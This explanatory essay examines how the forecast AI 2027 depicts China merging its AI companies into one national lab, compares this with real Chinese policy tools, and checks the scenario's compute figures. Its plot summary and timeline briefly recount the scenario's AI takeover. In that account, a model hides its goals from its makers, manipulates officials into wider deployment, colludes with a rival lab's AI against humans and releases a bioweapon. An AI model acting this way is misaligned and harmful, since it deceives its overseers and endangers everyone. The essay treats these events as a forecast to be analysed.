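# The merged Chinese national AI lab in AI 2027 and similar forecasts

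## What is AI 2027, and what part does China play in it?

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), forecasts the near future of artificial intelligence in the form of a story. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group, published it online on 3 April 2025. The story starts in mid-2025 and moves forward a month or a season at a time until December 2027, when an American company builds artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. China is the United States' rival throughout the story, and in mid-2026 its government begins to merge the country's AI companies into one national project. By the autumn of 2027 that project is only two months behind the Americans, who are arguing over whether to stop and check that their AI is safe.

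### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote an essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which told the next five years as a story and promised a sequel. OpenAI then hired him, which limited what he could say in public, and the sequel had to wait until he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write it. (Scott Alexander, a co-author, tells this history on his blog, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.)

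Kokotajlo's 2021 essay has a decent record. He foresaw chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves. He also foresaw US restrictions on chip sales to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He expected a flood of AI propaganda to split Americans into separate internets, but in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he conceded that he had basically been wrong about this. He also conceded that he had overestimated how fast new chip factories would start up. Apart from the chip restrictions, he was better at predicting what the software would do than what people would do with it, which is relevant to a forecast about a decision of the Chinese state.

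The other authors are Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and Alexander, who rewrote the group's material in a livelier style. They took advice from over 100 people, including dozens of AI governance experts. The team wrote "We aren't China experts" in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August 2026.

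They wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next. They started with the period up to mid-2025, took it as given, and wrote the following one, continuing until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times, and also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the moves of companies and governments. The first ending was a catastrophe. They later added a more hopeful one, starting from roughly the same premises.

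A full story is much less likely to come true than any single claim in it, as Kokotajlo told Collier. He thinks the exercise is still worthwhile because filling in every step shows the writer which futures are coherent and which have gaps. Lifland described the same tradeoff in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, saying the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail. Some details are therefore there because the format required them. The story had to put the Chinese project somewhere, so the choice of a particular nuclear power plant doesn't mean the authors thought that site was likely.

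### What kind of claim it is

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* states in the foreword to its web edition that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. This also applies to the hopeful ending. Its authors think the central choice in that ending, to slow down, is better than racing, but they reject many of the other decisions in it. Their recommendations came later, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

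When AI 2027 was published, 2027 was its forecasters' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later, and Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human coders was 2030. After several newspapers reported that the forecasters were pushing back their date, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* replied that they had never been confident of 2027.

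Through the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extrapolates trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, according to the AI Futures Project. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and the effects compound. The project says that progress from a system that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats all humans at everything could be about five times slower or faster than shown. By October 2027, the scenario relies on guesses about the strategy of AIs smarter than people. The project compares this to predicting the chess moves of a much better player.

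In AI 2027, the Chinese merger begins in mid-2026. AI 2027 places more confidence in its chapters on 2025 and 2026 than in later ones, but that gives the merger little support, because it is a guess about what the Communist Party's leadership would decide rather than an extrapolation from a trend.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, with most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. By August the team put the pace at 70–90%, though it counted the chapter in which China starts its merger as more of a miss. On 10 November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will likely arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things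 down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of the first milestone before 2029. The largest single reason for the shift to earlier dates was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, of how fast Anthropic is now advancing. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is already progressing 1.7 times as fast as it historically did, a point the scenario reaches five months later.

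### The companies and the terms

The two main companies in AI 2027 are fictional. OpenBrain is the leading American AI company, and AI 2027 places its American competitors three to nine months behind it. DeepCent is the leading Chinese company. AI 2027 says it invented both to avoid singling out a real company. A footnote names DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba as Chinese companies with strong projects, and "DeepCent" looks like a blend of the first two.

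No real company matches OpenBrain very well. By February 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that the American race was closer than predicted, with perhaps zero to two months between the top companies. Any claim about how far China is behind OpenBrain therefore applies only roughly to the real world.

These companies are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use loosely. In the AI 2027 team's charts of their own forecasts, it means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A single such system could draft a patent application and debug an operating system, each as well as the best people in that trade.

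Getting there takes compute, the computing power of AI chips, which companies use both to train models and to run them. The compute used in a training run is measured in arithmetic operations. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, and in the story OpenBrain's new datacenters can perform 10²⁸ in 150 days. AI 2027 calls this a thousand times more than GPT-4, but its own figures give 500. A stock of chips is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, so two chips with half that performance each count as one. OpenBrain's network of datacenters has 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025.

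China has trouble getting advanced AI chips because the US government restricts their sale to China through export controls. Unlike OpenBrain, DeepCent cannot order the newest chips. In the story, China relies on smuggled chips, older chips that it buys, and domestic chips about three years behind the best.

A company that trains a model owns its weights, the numbers the model has learned, which are stored in a file. For one of OpenBrain's models, the file is about 3 terabytes, small enough for an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it.

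AI 2027 uses its own term, the "AI R&D progress multiplier", for how many times faster a company's algorithms improve with AI help than they would without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish, so this is a stronger claim than saying that programmers write code 1.5 times as fast.

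The multiplier covers only algorithms. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to growth in compute, which AI does not speed up in the same way. So when OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 10, its overall progress is only about five times the normal rate. The multiplier is also a relative speed, so a higher one brings diminishing returns sooner. If human researchers would have reached them after five to ten years, a project with a multiplier of 100 reaches them after 18 to 37 days.

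In the story OpenBrain's multiplier climbs like this:

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's most advanced model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

At a multiplier of 50, OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so even a gap of a few months becomes large.

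### The plot

In the story, OpenBrain spends 2026 using Agent-1 to speed up its own research. China, short of chips, starts to merge its AI companies around DeepCent in mid-2026, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of Agent-2. OpenBrain automates coding in March with Agent-3. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers did not intend, and it quietly works against them. The safety team collects inconclusive signs of this and asks the company to shelve the model. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the White House places officials on a joint committee that oversees the company, and the people in charge have to decide whether to continue. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending they continue, and the US government spreads OpenBrain's AIs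 through the military and the administration. The AIs direct a rapid build-up of robots, and once there are enough robots the AI releases a bioweapon that kills all humans. In the "slowdown" ending the United States combines its leading AI projects under OpenBrain, brings in outside researchers, and goes back to models whose reasoning people can monitor. These help to build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of company leaders and government officials. China's AI is also superintelligent by then, but it is misaligned and weaker than the American one, and the United States gets its cooperation in exchange for resources in deep space.

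China has very little to do with the technical side of AI 2027. OpenBrain's researchers build Agent-4, and they would have had the same trouble controlling it if DeepCent had never existed. China's role is to influence what Americans decide. After the theft, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. In August 2027, officials know that AI is deeply unpopular with voters, but they carry on because they expect to lose catastrophically to China otherwise. When the safety team asks for Agent-4 to be shelved, the company's leaders answer that DeepCent is two months behind and that a pause could hand over the lead. Executives repeat the argument to the oversight committee in October. In the race ending, the AI itself uses the argument to persuade people to deploy it ever more widely.

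In its summary of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project lists as a takeaway that an international race towards superintelligence will lead to cutting corners on safety. It gives the example that China is just a few months behind.

The Chinese leaders in the story reason in much the same way. They are as afraid of losing as the Americans are, and with more reason, since all of China has 10% of the world's compute in August 2027 and OpenBrain alone has 20%. They raise the possibility of an arms control treaty with American diplomats but make no progress. AI 2027 says China's only remaining advantage by then is that almost all of its compute is working for a single project.

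## How does the scenario turn rival Chinese companies into one project?

In AI 2027, the merger starts when China's leader changes his mind about AI, and it takes about a year. The short chapter "Mid 2026: China Wakes Up" covers the decision, and its footnotes give most of the detail about how the companies combine.

### Why the leader changes his mind

At the start of the chapter, Chinese AI companies get little help from the state. DeepCent does impressive work with few chips, but its models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best. The AI Futures Project compares this gap with the one between DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and OpenAI's o1, a model of similar ability released a month earlier. The project thinks the true gap was wider, because OpenAI probably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before it released o1.

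The unnamed General Secretary of the Communist Party has long wanted to put more effort into manufacturing and avoid American "post-industrial decadence". He is suspicious of software companies, although the Party has been trying hard to build up China's semiconductor industry. Then Party hawks warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he commits to the big AI push he had been trying to avoid.

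AI 2027 doesn't link the hawks' warning to any particular event. OpenBrain released Agent-1 a few months earlier, which could have alarmed them, but that is a guess. A six-month gap would be hard for a politician to notice, since DeepCent's best model in mid-2026 could do roughly what OpenBrain's could at the start of the year.

The AI Futures Project gives a simpler motive in its summary of the story, which is that China knows it is falling behind, largely for lack of compute, and sends its new chips to one place to catch up. Its follow-up essay, *Why America Wins*, explains that China can match a leading American company only by pooling its chips, because no Chinese company has many by itself. DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute, compared with about 15% for Google.

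This is a good reason to pool chips, but a weaker reason to merge research teams. A government that had just decided AI was important could give most of the chips to its two or three best companies and let them compete. In AI 2027, the General Secretary never considers taking AI seriously without also merging the companies. DeepSeek built R1 without a merger, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that competition was working.

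The real leadership also took up AI earlier than the fictional one. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) notes that the government's 2017 AI plan already listed general AI models as a research goal. In October 2018, Xi Jinping held a Politburo study session on AI and called it a strategic lever for winning the global technology competition. Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, argues against a common view that Beijing mostly wants to spread practical AI through the economy. The General Secretary in AI 2027 fits the common view better. Either way, Xi had been giving speeches about AI for years, so "waking up" would be a matter of degree for him.

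Some people who take AI 2027 seriously also doubt this part. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, predicts less "waking up" than the scenario shows, but also fiercer competition and a more impressive China. On this view, China can be a dangerous competitor even if Beijing doesn't suddenly change its mind about AI.

### The steps of the merger

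The first step is what AI 2027 calls an "immediate information-sharing mechanism" between the companies. At first they share only ideas, because they are mostly finishing work they had already started. For example, a company that has found a cheaper way to train a model would now explain it to its competitors.

By the end of 2026 the companies are also sharing model weights and dividing tasks among their datacenters. One campus might run pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text), while another generates synthetic data for that run and a third runs research experiments. This is a much bigger commitment than sharing ideas, because a company can't take its weights back once a competitor has a copy, and while its datacenter is making data for a shared model, it isn't training the company's own.

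In the last step, all the best researchers merge into a "DeepCent-led collective" that shares its algorithmic insights, datasets and compute. This takes a year, which would end around mid-2027. The researchers will eventually move to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a guarded site at a nuclear power plant where DeepCent is getting a new datacenter. AI 2027 doesn't describe the last researchers joining, but by August 2027 almost all of China's compute goes to DeepCent.

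The chapter is a little unclear about how far the merger has got by mid-2026. It counts almost half of China's AI compute as already "working for" the collective, but a footnote to the same sentence limits the sharing to ideas. Most likely, this compute belongs to companies that have joined but still use most of it for their own projects.

The table compares these steps with how the US government treats its own AI companies. From November 2027 on, the events depend on the scenario's ending.

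| Date in the story | The Chinese project | The US government and its AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | The General Secretary starts the merger, and companies begin sharing ideas | The companies compete |
| Late 2026 | The companies share weights and split tasks between datacenters | The Defense Department starts contracting with OpenBrain |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 with the merger still under way | The President decides not to nationalize OpenBrain |
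| About mid-2027 | The best researchers are due to have joined the collective | OpenBrain's competitors ask for rules to slow it down, and fail |
| August 2027 | Almost all of China's compute works for DeepCent | The White House makes a contingency plan to give competitors' datacenters to OpenBrain |
| November 2027, race ending | DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary offers concessions in return for a pause | The President turns him down; the companies stay separate |
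| November 2027, slowdown ending | DeepCent catches up | The government merges the leading companies' projects into OpenBrain |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | DeepCent works entirely from the CDZ | OpenBrain and DeepCent have AIs of similar ability |
| January 2028, slowdown ending | The Party orders DeepCent to use a quick method of aligning its AI | OpenBrain builds a safer model and starts to regain its lead |
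| Early 2028, race ending | DeepCent's AI secretly agrees with OpenBrain's to work together against the humans | Officials increasingly rely on OpenBrain's AI for advice |

China therefore starts to merge its companies about 16 months before the United States, which never merges its own in the race ending. In February 2027 a staffer writes the US President a memo with options that range from business as usual to full nationalization. His advisers from the tech industry tell him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security requirements in OpenBrain's contract.

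This argument applies to China too, although nobody in Beijing makes it in the story. DeepCent came within six months of OpenBrain as an independent company with far fewer chips, and the General Secretary is about to reorganize it.

*Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, lists the speed of the Chinese merger, "starting in 2026 and being near-complete by 2027", among its conservative assumptions. The essay argues that America stays ahead, and this assumption is conservative because it favors China. A slower merger would widen America's lead. The AI Futures Project's best guess may therefore well have been a slower merger.

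### What the scenario leaves out

AI 2027 calls the policy "nationalization", which usually means that the state takes ownership, but the story never shows this happening. A footnote suggests that it doesn't happen, since it mentions companies that had already ordered chips for other purposes and "don't want to contribute 100% of their compute to the national AI effort". So in mid-2026, Chinese companies can still refuse some of what the state wants. By the end of the year, over 90% of new chips go to the CDZ, and AI 2027 doesn't explain how the state overcame the companies' objections.

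It's also unclear what legal instrument, if any, the General Secretary uses. He could issue a decree, pass a law, buy shares or just make phone calls, and the companies would have different ways to resist each.

The scenario only partly explains who is in charge. The Party can overrule the project on technical matters, since DeepCent has to use the alignment method the Party picks in January 2028. But the scenario doesn't mention any ministry or commission between the General Secretary and DeepCent, and it never mentions the heads of the other companies. In the American merger, by contrast, the CEOs bargain with the President and get places in the new leadership.

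Ordinary internet services seem to continue, because part of China's compute is still running social networks and recommendation algorithms. AI 2027 doesn't cover what happens to the companies' AI products. If Tencent's best researchers leave for the collective, Tencent might keep selling an ageing chatbot, or it might sell DeepCent's. Tencent and Alibaba also have shareholders worldwide, who would lose something valuable if the state moved the companies' best AI teams elsewhere, but AI 2027 doesn't mention compensation, lawsuits or a fall in share prices.

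Finally, AI 2027 skips the decision about whether to keep releasing models openly. Real Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download, and a secret national project would presumably have to stop doing this with its strongest ones. Beijing would lose some benefits, since free Chinese models win users abroad, put pressure on American companies' prices, and make the Chinese companies more attractive to researchers who want the world to see their work. The General Secretary might decide that secrecy was worth giving up these benefits.

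I expect the project's speed to depend more on how researchers are treated than on who owns the shares. *Why America Wins* argues that many researchers will quit if you put them on a secure military base and ban their phones. The scenario puts China's best researchers in similar conditions and doesn't mention any of them quitting.

### What Beijing could use in reality

China already has a doctrine for large national technology projects, the "new whole-nation system" (also translated as "new national system"). Johnson's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* describes a system in which the Party leadership chooses the missions, ministries coordinate them, and state-owned companies, universities, national laboratories and favored technology companies such as Huawei do the work. Private companies count as "social resources", and the state uses political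 incentives to align them with its goals. The participants cooperate through consortia and alliances formed for particular tasks. Beijing credits the system with its Moon landings, the Beidou satellite navigation network and the C919 airliner.

A consortium is much looser than the collective in AI 2027, because its members remain separate organizations. For AI, Johnson says the state builds computing centers, pays for research and sets standards, while companies like Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to put breakthroughs to use at scale. According to Geopolitechs' *Tech Policy in the Decision of China's 3rd Plenary*, the Party's 2024 Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic policy, went further and promised to support capable private companies in leading major national projects. Under this policy, DeepCent could lead a national AI project, but its competitors wouldn't have to give up their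 own research.

The obvious body to run such a project is the Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party announced in March 2023. Zheng, in *China's new Communist Party body to drive tech self-reliance*, reported that it first met that July. Naughton (2023) explains its creation as a turn towards central direction, giving more priority to mission-driven research, after several years of bottom-up experiments and reorganization. The Hoover Institution (2025) describes its job as "unified leadership" of the country's science and technology agenda, including holding people to account for results. IGCC (2025), a University of California research institute, thinks the commission has brought Chinese science policy almost all the way back to the centralized, Party-led system of the Cold War.

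The commission could fill the gap in AI 2027 between the General Secretary and DeepCent. It could tell the companies what to work on and check that they did it. But running a research lab is a different job, and the commission would still need someone to decide which rival team trains the next model.

The closest real counterpart to the DeepCent-led collective is a project to build chipmaking machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the tiny circuits on advanced chips. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), which summarized the investigation, former engineers from the Dutch company ASML built it under fake names, using parts from older ASML machines. StratNews Global's *China’s Manhattan Project Targets Semiconductors* adds that the project is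 part of a strategy run by Ding Xuexiang, who heads the commission, and that Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers.

So Beijing can run a secret national project with one company at its center, much as AI 2027 imagines. But TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* notes that the effort is part of a six-year drive, whereas DeepCent's collective has one year. Cooperation was also easier to arrange because China had no machine of this kind, so a company that helped build one didn't have to shut down a competing product. Alibaba and ByteDance each have their own AI models, and the merger in AI 2027 would require them to put their best people and chips into another company's.

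Beijing can also influence private companies directly, through tools such as the "golden share", a small stake that comes with special rights. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1% of a company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). In January 2023 an investment fund set up by the internet regulator took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser. AsiaFundManagers reported that a similar stake in a ByteDance subsidiary gave the state one of three directors, who has a say in strategy, acquisitions and profit allocation.

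A director like this could urge a company to join a national AI project, and would hear early if the company was delaying. But one director out of three can't outvote the others. The stakes are in particular subsidiaries, which may not be the ones that employ the AI researchers. The rights listed in 2016 concern content and don't include a right to give a company's model weights to a competitor.

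Companies probably fear the state's regulators more than they fear its directors. According to the Asia Society, the internet regulator blocked the ride-hailing company DiDi's app and stopped it from registering new users after DiDi listed its shares in New York, and DiDi eventually delisted. An AI company that remembers this might join a national project after a single phone call, without any change in the law or in its ownership. This is the quickest route to the merger in AI 2027. But compliance would be harder to check than it is with an app ban, because officials would struggle to tell whether a research team had shared its best ideas.

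Beijing has also carried out full corporate mergers quickly. In 2014 China had two big state-owned train makers, CNR and CSR. Beijing Review (2014) described "cutthroat competition" between them and hopes that a merger would reduce waste and strengthen Chinese train makers abroad. It called the case unusual because state company mergers normally have a strong company take over a failing one, and these two were evenly matched. They first announced the merger on 30 October, according to Shine's *CRRC debuts*, and agreed terms on 30 December, according to Railway Gazette's *CNR and CSR agree merger terms*. The new company, CRRC, launched on 1 June 2015. Railway Gazette reported that CRRC had 175,700 employees and that its two predecessors had together held over 90% of the Chinese market.

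The merger of the train makers CSR and CNR took seven months, less than the year that AI 2027 allows, and the motives were similar. But the state controlled both companies. The merger needed the consent of the State Council, China's cabinet, and the approval of SASAC, the agency that supervises the central government's companies, as SASAC's *CRRC Corporation Limited* (2016) records. CNR's shareholders then received 1.1 CSR shares for each of their own. SASAC has no such authority over Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek. The AI 2027 scenario also requires more than a legal merger. CRRC still had 46 subsidiaries in 2016, and a train maker can leave most of its factories running as before, but an AI project gains little from a merger unless the researchers start working together.

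If Beijing tried this, its easiest option would probably be a consortium under the commission, with DeepCent in Huawei's role and the regulators in the background. The consortium could plausibly get companies to exchange ideas and accept rationing of new chips within a few months. Getting them to share weights and divide up training runs by the end of the first year would be harder, because each company would be giving away its main product. Neither CRRC nor the lithography project is much of a precedent for the last step, merging the best researchers of several private companies into one workforce within a year.

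## How much computing power does the merged project get, and do the numbers hold?

In AI 2027, the merged project's compute grows from a little under 1.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 to about 6 million in August 2027. Both totals follow from percentages in the footnotes and don't appear in the text. The percentages are sometimes inconsistent. Most of the discrepancies are small, but a few make DeepCent look stronger than it should.

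### What the scenario gives it

In mid-2026 China has 3 million H100-equivalents, or 12% of the world's AI compute. That is twice what it had a year earlier. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project lists where the extra 1.5 million came from. Dividing its totals by its chip counts shows how much each kind of chip is worth:

| Source of new chips, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
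|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled Nvidia GB300s | 60,000 | 7.5 | 450,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910Cs | 2 million | 0.4 | 800,000 |
| Legal imports of weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20 | 1 million | 0.25 | 250,000 |

One smuggled GB300 counts for as much as 19 Huawei chips, but Huawei still supplies more than half of the new compute because it makes so many.

The next table shows where the compute goes. I have marked the figures that the story leaves the reader to work out.

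| Date in the story | All of China | In the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) | Working for DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 million | Site just created | Almost 1.5 million (derived) |
| February 2027 | 5 million (derived) | 2 million, or 40% | No figure |
| August 2027 | 8.3 million (derived) | 5 million, or 60% | 6.25 million, or 75% (derived) |

The zone fills up because over 80% of China's new chips go there from mid-2026, and over 90% by the end of that year. Some chips stay out of the project because of internet services and the companies' earlier orders. Much of China's compute is also in small, scattered clusters, which are of little use for training a large model. By August 2027, DeepCent uses another 15% of the country's compute outside the zone for less sensitive work. The only chips left out by then are at sites with weak security, because China fears American cyberattacks.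 A quarter of China's AI compute would therefore be at such sites.

At first, DeepCent can't make full use of this computing power. To train a model, it has to connect a huge number of chips of several different kinds. According to the AI Futures Project, this strains the network between the chips and makes the training code slower and more likely to fail. The Huawei chips also can't run CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programmers use. In the story, DeepCent puts Agent-2 to work on these problems after stealing it, and within about a month it uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

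### Checking the arithmetic

The mid-2026 figures hold up. If 3 million is 12% of the world's compute, the world total is 25 million. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the scenario's research supplement on chips, projects 18 million at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later, so 25 million is about right for the middle of 2026.

The February 2027 figures are harder to reconcile. If the zone's 2 million H100-equivalents are 40% of China's compute, then China has 5 million and has gained 2 million since mid-2026. Sending 80% of the new chips to the zone would give it only 1.6 million, and even 90% would give it only 1.8 million. The footnote's 2 million comes from counting from early 2026, when China had half as much compute as in February 2027. That makes 2.5 million new H100-equivalents, and 80% of them is 2 million. But the zone doesn't exist until mid-2026, so the sum works only if DeepCent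 later moves in chips that China had received earlier in the year. It could do this, but the story doesn't mention it.

In the same month, OpenBrain is supposed to have twice as much compute as DeepCent. Dean gives OpenBrain an average of 7 million in the first quarter of 2027, so DeepCent would need 3.5 million, or 70% of China's total. It has 2 million in the zone and presumably uses some chips elsewhere, but the remaining 1.5 million would be a lot to have outside the zone.

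The zone's own numbers for August 2027 are consistent. It has gained 3 million chips since February while the country has gained 3.3 million, so about 90% of the new chips went there. This matches a footnote in which the zone's share of new chips rises from 80% in late 2026 to nearly 100%, although in an earlier footnote the share is already above 90% by the end of 2026.

The figures for DeepCent's total are inconsistent. In the August chapter, "almost all" of China's compute works for DeepCent, but 60% plus 15% is only 75%. The chapter also compares OpenBrain's 20% of world compute with 10% for DeepCent. That 10% is all of China's share, so DeepCent's should be about 7.5%, and OpenBrain should have 2.7 times as much compute instead of twice as much.

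A second discrepancy cancels most of this one. Dean expects OpenBrain to have about 16–18% of the world's compute around August, less than the 20% in the story. His third-quarter average for OpenBrain is 12 million H100-equivalents, 1.9 times DeepCent's 6.25 million. So "about two to one" is a fair description of the forecast, even though the percentages in the chapter don't produce that ratio.

At least one number is wrong. A footnote to the September 2027 chapter puts OpenBrain's project at 100 million H100-equivalents, as many as Dean expects the entire world to have at the end of the year.

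The AI Futures Project's short summary of the scenario is less reliable on computing power than the full text, because it makes the zone about twice as big. In the summary, all of China's new AI chips go to the zone, which has 10% of the world's compute in 2026. In the full text, some new chips go elsewhere, and the zone has roughly 4–5% of the world's compute in February 2027 and 6% in August.

There is also some confusion about how much compute China was using for AGI before the merger. In one passage Dean puts it at 20% of Chinese compute in late 2024, or 3% of the world's. In another he starts from 40%, but says that this comes to 2% of the world's. He thinks China was using about 14% of the world's compute at the time. Twenty percent of that is 2.8%, and 40% is 5.6%, so the 40% is probably a mistake. It makes a difference to how much the merger achieves. Dean expects China to devote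 90% of its compute to AGI by the end of 2027, which multiplies the effort by 4.5 if it started at 20%, but only by 2.25 if it started at 40%. (Growth in the number of chips comes on top of this.)

Even China's total share varies from one document to another:

| Document and date | China's share of world compute | The merged project's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, mid-2026 | 12% | Almost 6% |
| AI 2027, August 2027 | 10% | 7.5%, though the text gives 10% |
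| Dean's supplement, end of 2027 | 13% | 12% |
| *Why America Wins*, 2026–2027 | 15% | 10% |

These are all rough estimates, and differences of a few percentage points are within their uncertainty. They may also measure different things. Dean's 14% for late 2024 is the share of compute that Chinese companies used, which is larger than the share they owned. The four biggest Chinese internet companies owned 9%, and Dean added half of the compute owned in the "rest of the world" because a lot of it was in Malaysia and Singapore, and he thought Chinese companies were probably using it there or smuggling it home.

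The most relevant number for the story is how many chips are physically in China, because Beijing can tell a company in Shanghai to send its chips to the zone but can't move a rented datacenter out of Malaysia. The US government might also be able to make that datacenter's owner stop renting to DeepCent.

### Why pooling matters more than the national total

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China had 15%, and everyone else had 10%. The United States had five times as much compute as China, but its chips, like China's, were split among many companies, so no single American company had the full advantage. OpenAI had only 5–10% of the world's compute, and Google didn't use all of its 15% for AI.

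China can exploit this by pooling its compute. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, China puts 10 of its 15 percentage points into one project, while the leading American company grows to 15–20%. The Chinese project then has between half and two-thirds of that company's compute. DeepSeek, with 1%, would have had a fifteenth or less.

More chips would help China much less than a merger. If China raised its share of the world's compute from 15% to 20% and DeepSeek kept the same slice of the national total, DeepSeek would go from 1% of the world's compute to about 1.3%. A merger could give it 10% without any new chips.

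The gain would be smaller for other Chinese companies than for DeepSeek. By Dean's figures, the four big internet companies owned an average of a little over 2% of the world's compute each. If the project formed around one of them, pooling would multiply its compute by four or five instead of ten.

The other limit is that the Americans can concentrate their compute too. In August 2027, according to the AI Futures Project, the White House has a contingency plan to give OpenBrain other companies' datacenters, which would raise its share from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain would then have at least five times DeepCent's compute, and China would have no good response because it has already pooled most of its own.

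This can also happen gradually, without any government plan. Dean, who uses OpenAI as a stand-in for the leading company, expects its share to grow from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, simply because it earns more money and rents more chips. So far this forecast looks good. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Dean's supplement implies about 1.6 million for that period. (AI 2027 itself gives OpenBrain 2.5 million in late 2025, which was too high for any real company that only developed AI models.)

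Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 1.7 million at 10–15% of operating compute. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute every year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If both rates held for another year, OpenAI's share would rise by a third, to about 13–20%. A Chinese merger that began in mid-2026 would therefore be trying to catch up with a competitor whose share of the world's compute was growing.

### How much compute China has

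Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies owned. China's share had also been falling. This is the estimate that looks worst for AI 2027, which puts China's share at 12% only six months later.

But this count leaves out quite a lot. Epoch AI builds it mainly from Nvidia's reported sales to China, about 400,000 H100-equivalents since 2022, and from all the Ascend chips Huawei has made. It excludes smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and, because it covers only a few chipmakers, chips from Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors.

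Smuggling is the gap that matters most here, because smuggled chips are in China and a national project could use them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and news reports, disappeared on their way to a legitimate buyer. Epoch AI scales that total up to allow for smuggling that nobody caught, and down for allegations that may be false. The second multiplies the number of gray-market sellers inside China by how much a typical seller moves in a year. The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, and the second gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

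The range is wide because no one knows what fraction of smuggling gets caught. Trade records suggest there is a lot of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Adding 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises China's share from just over 5% to between 8% and 9%. China would then have had about 1.8 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. AI 2027 has no figure for that date, but steady growth between its figures of 1.5 million for mid-2025 and 3 million for mid-2026 would give about 2.1 million. AI 2027 was therefore fairly close on the number of chips and somewhat too high on China's share, partly because the rest of the world got more chips than forecast. It was also close on smuggling, assuming 450,000 H100-equivalents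 in the year to mid-2026, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 480,000 for calendar year 2025.

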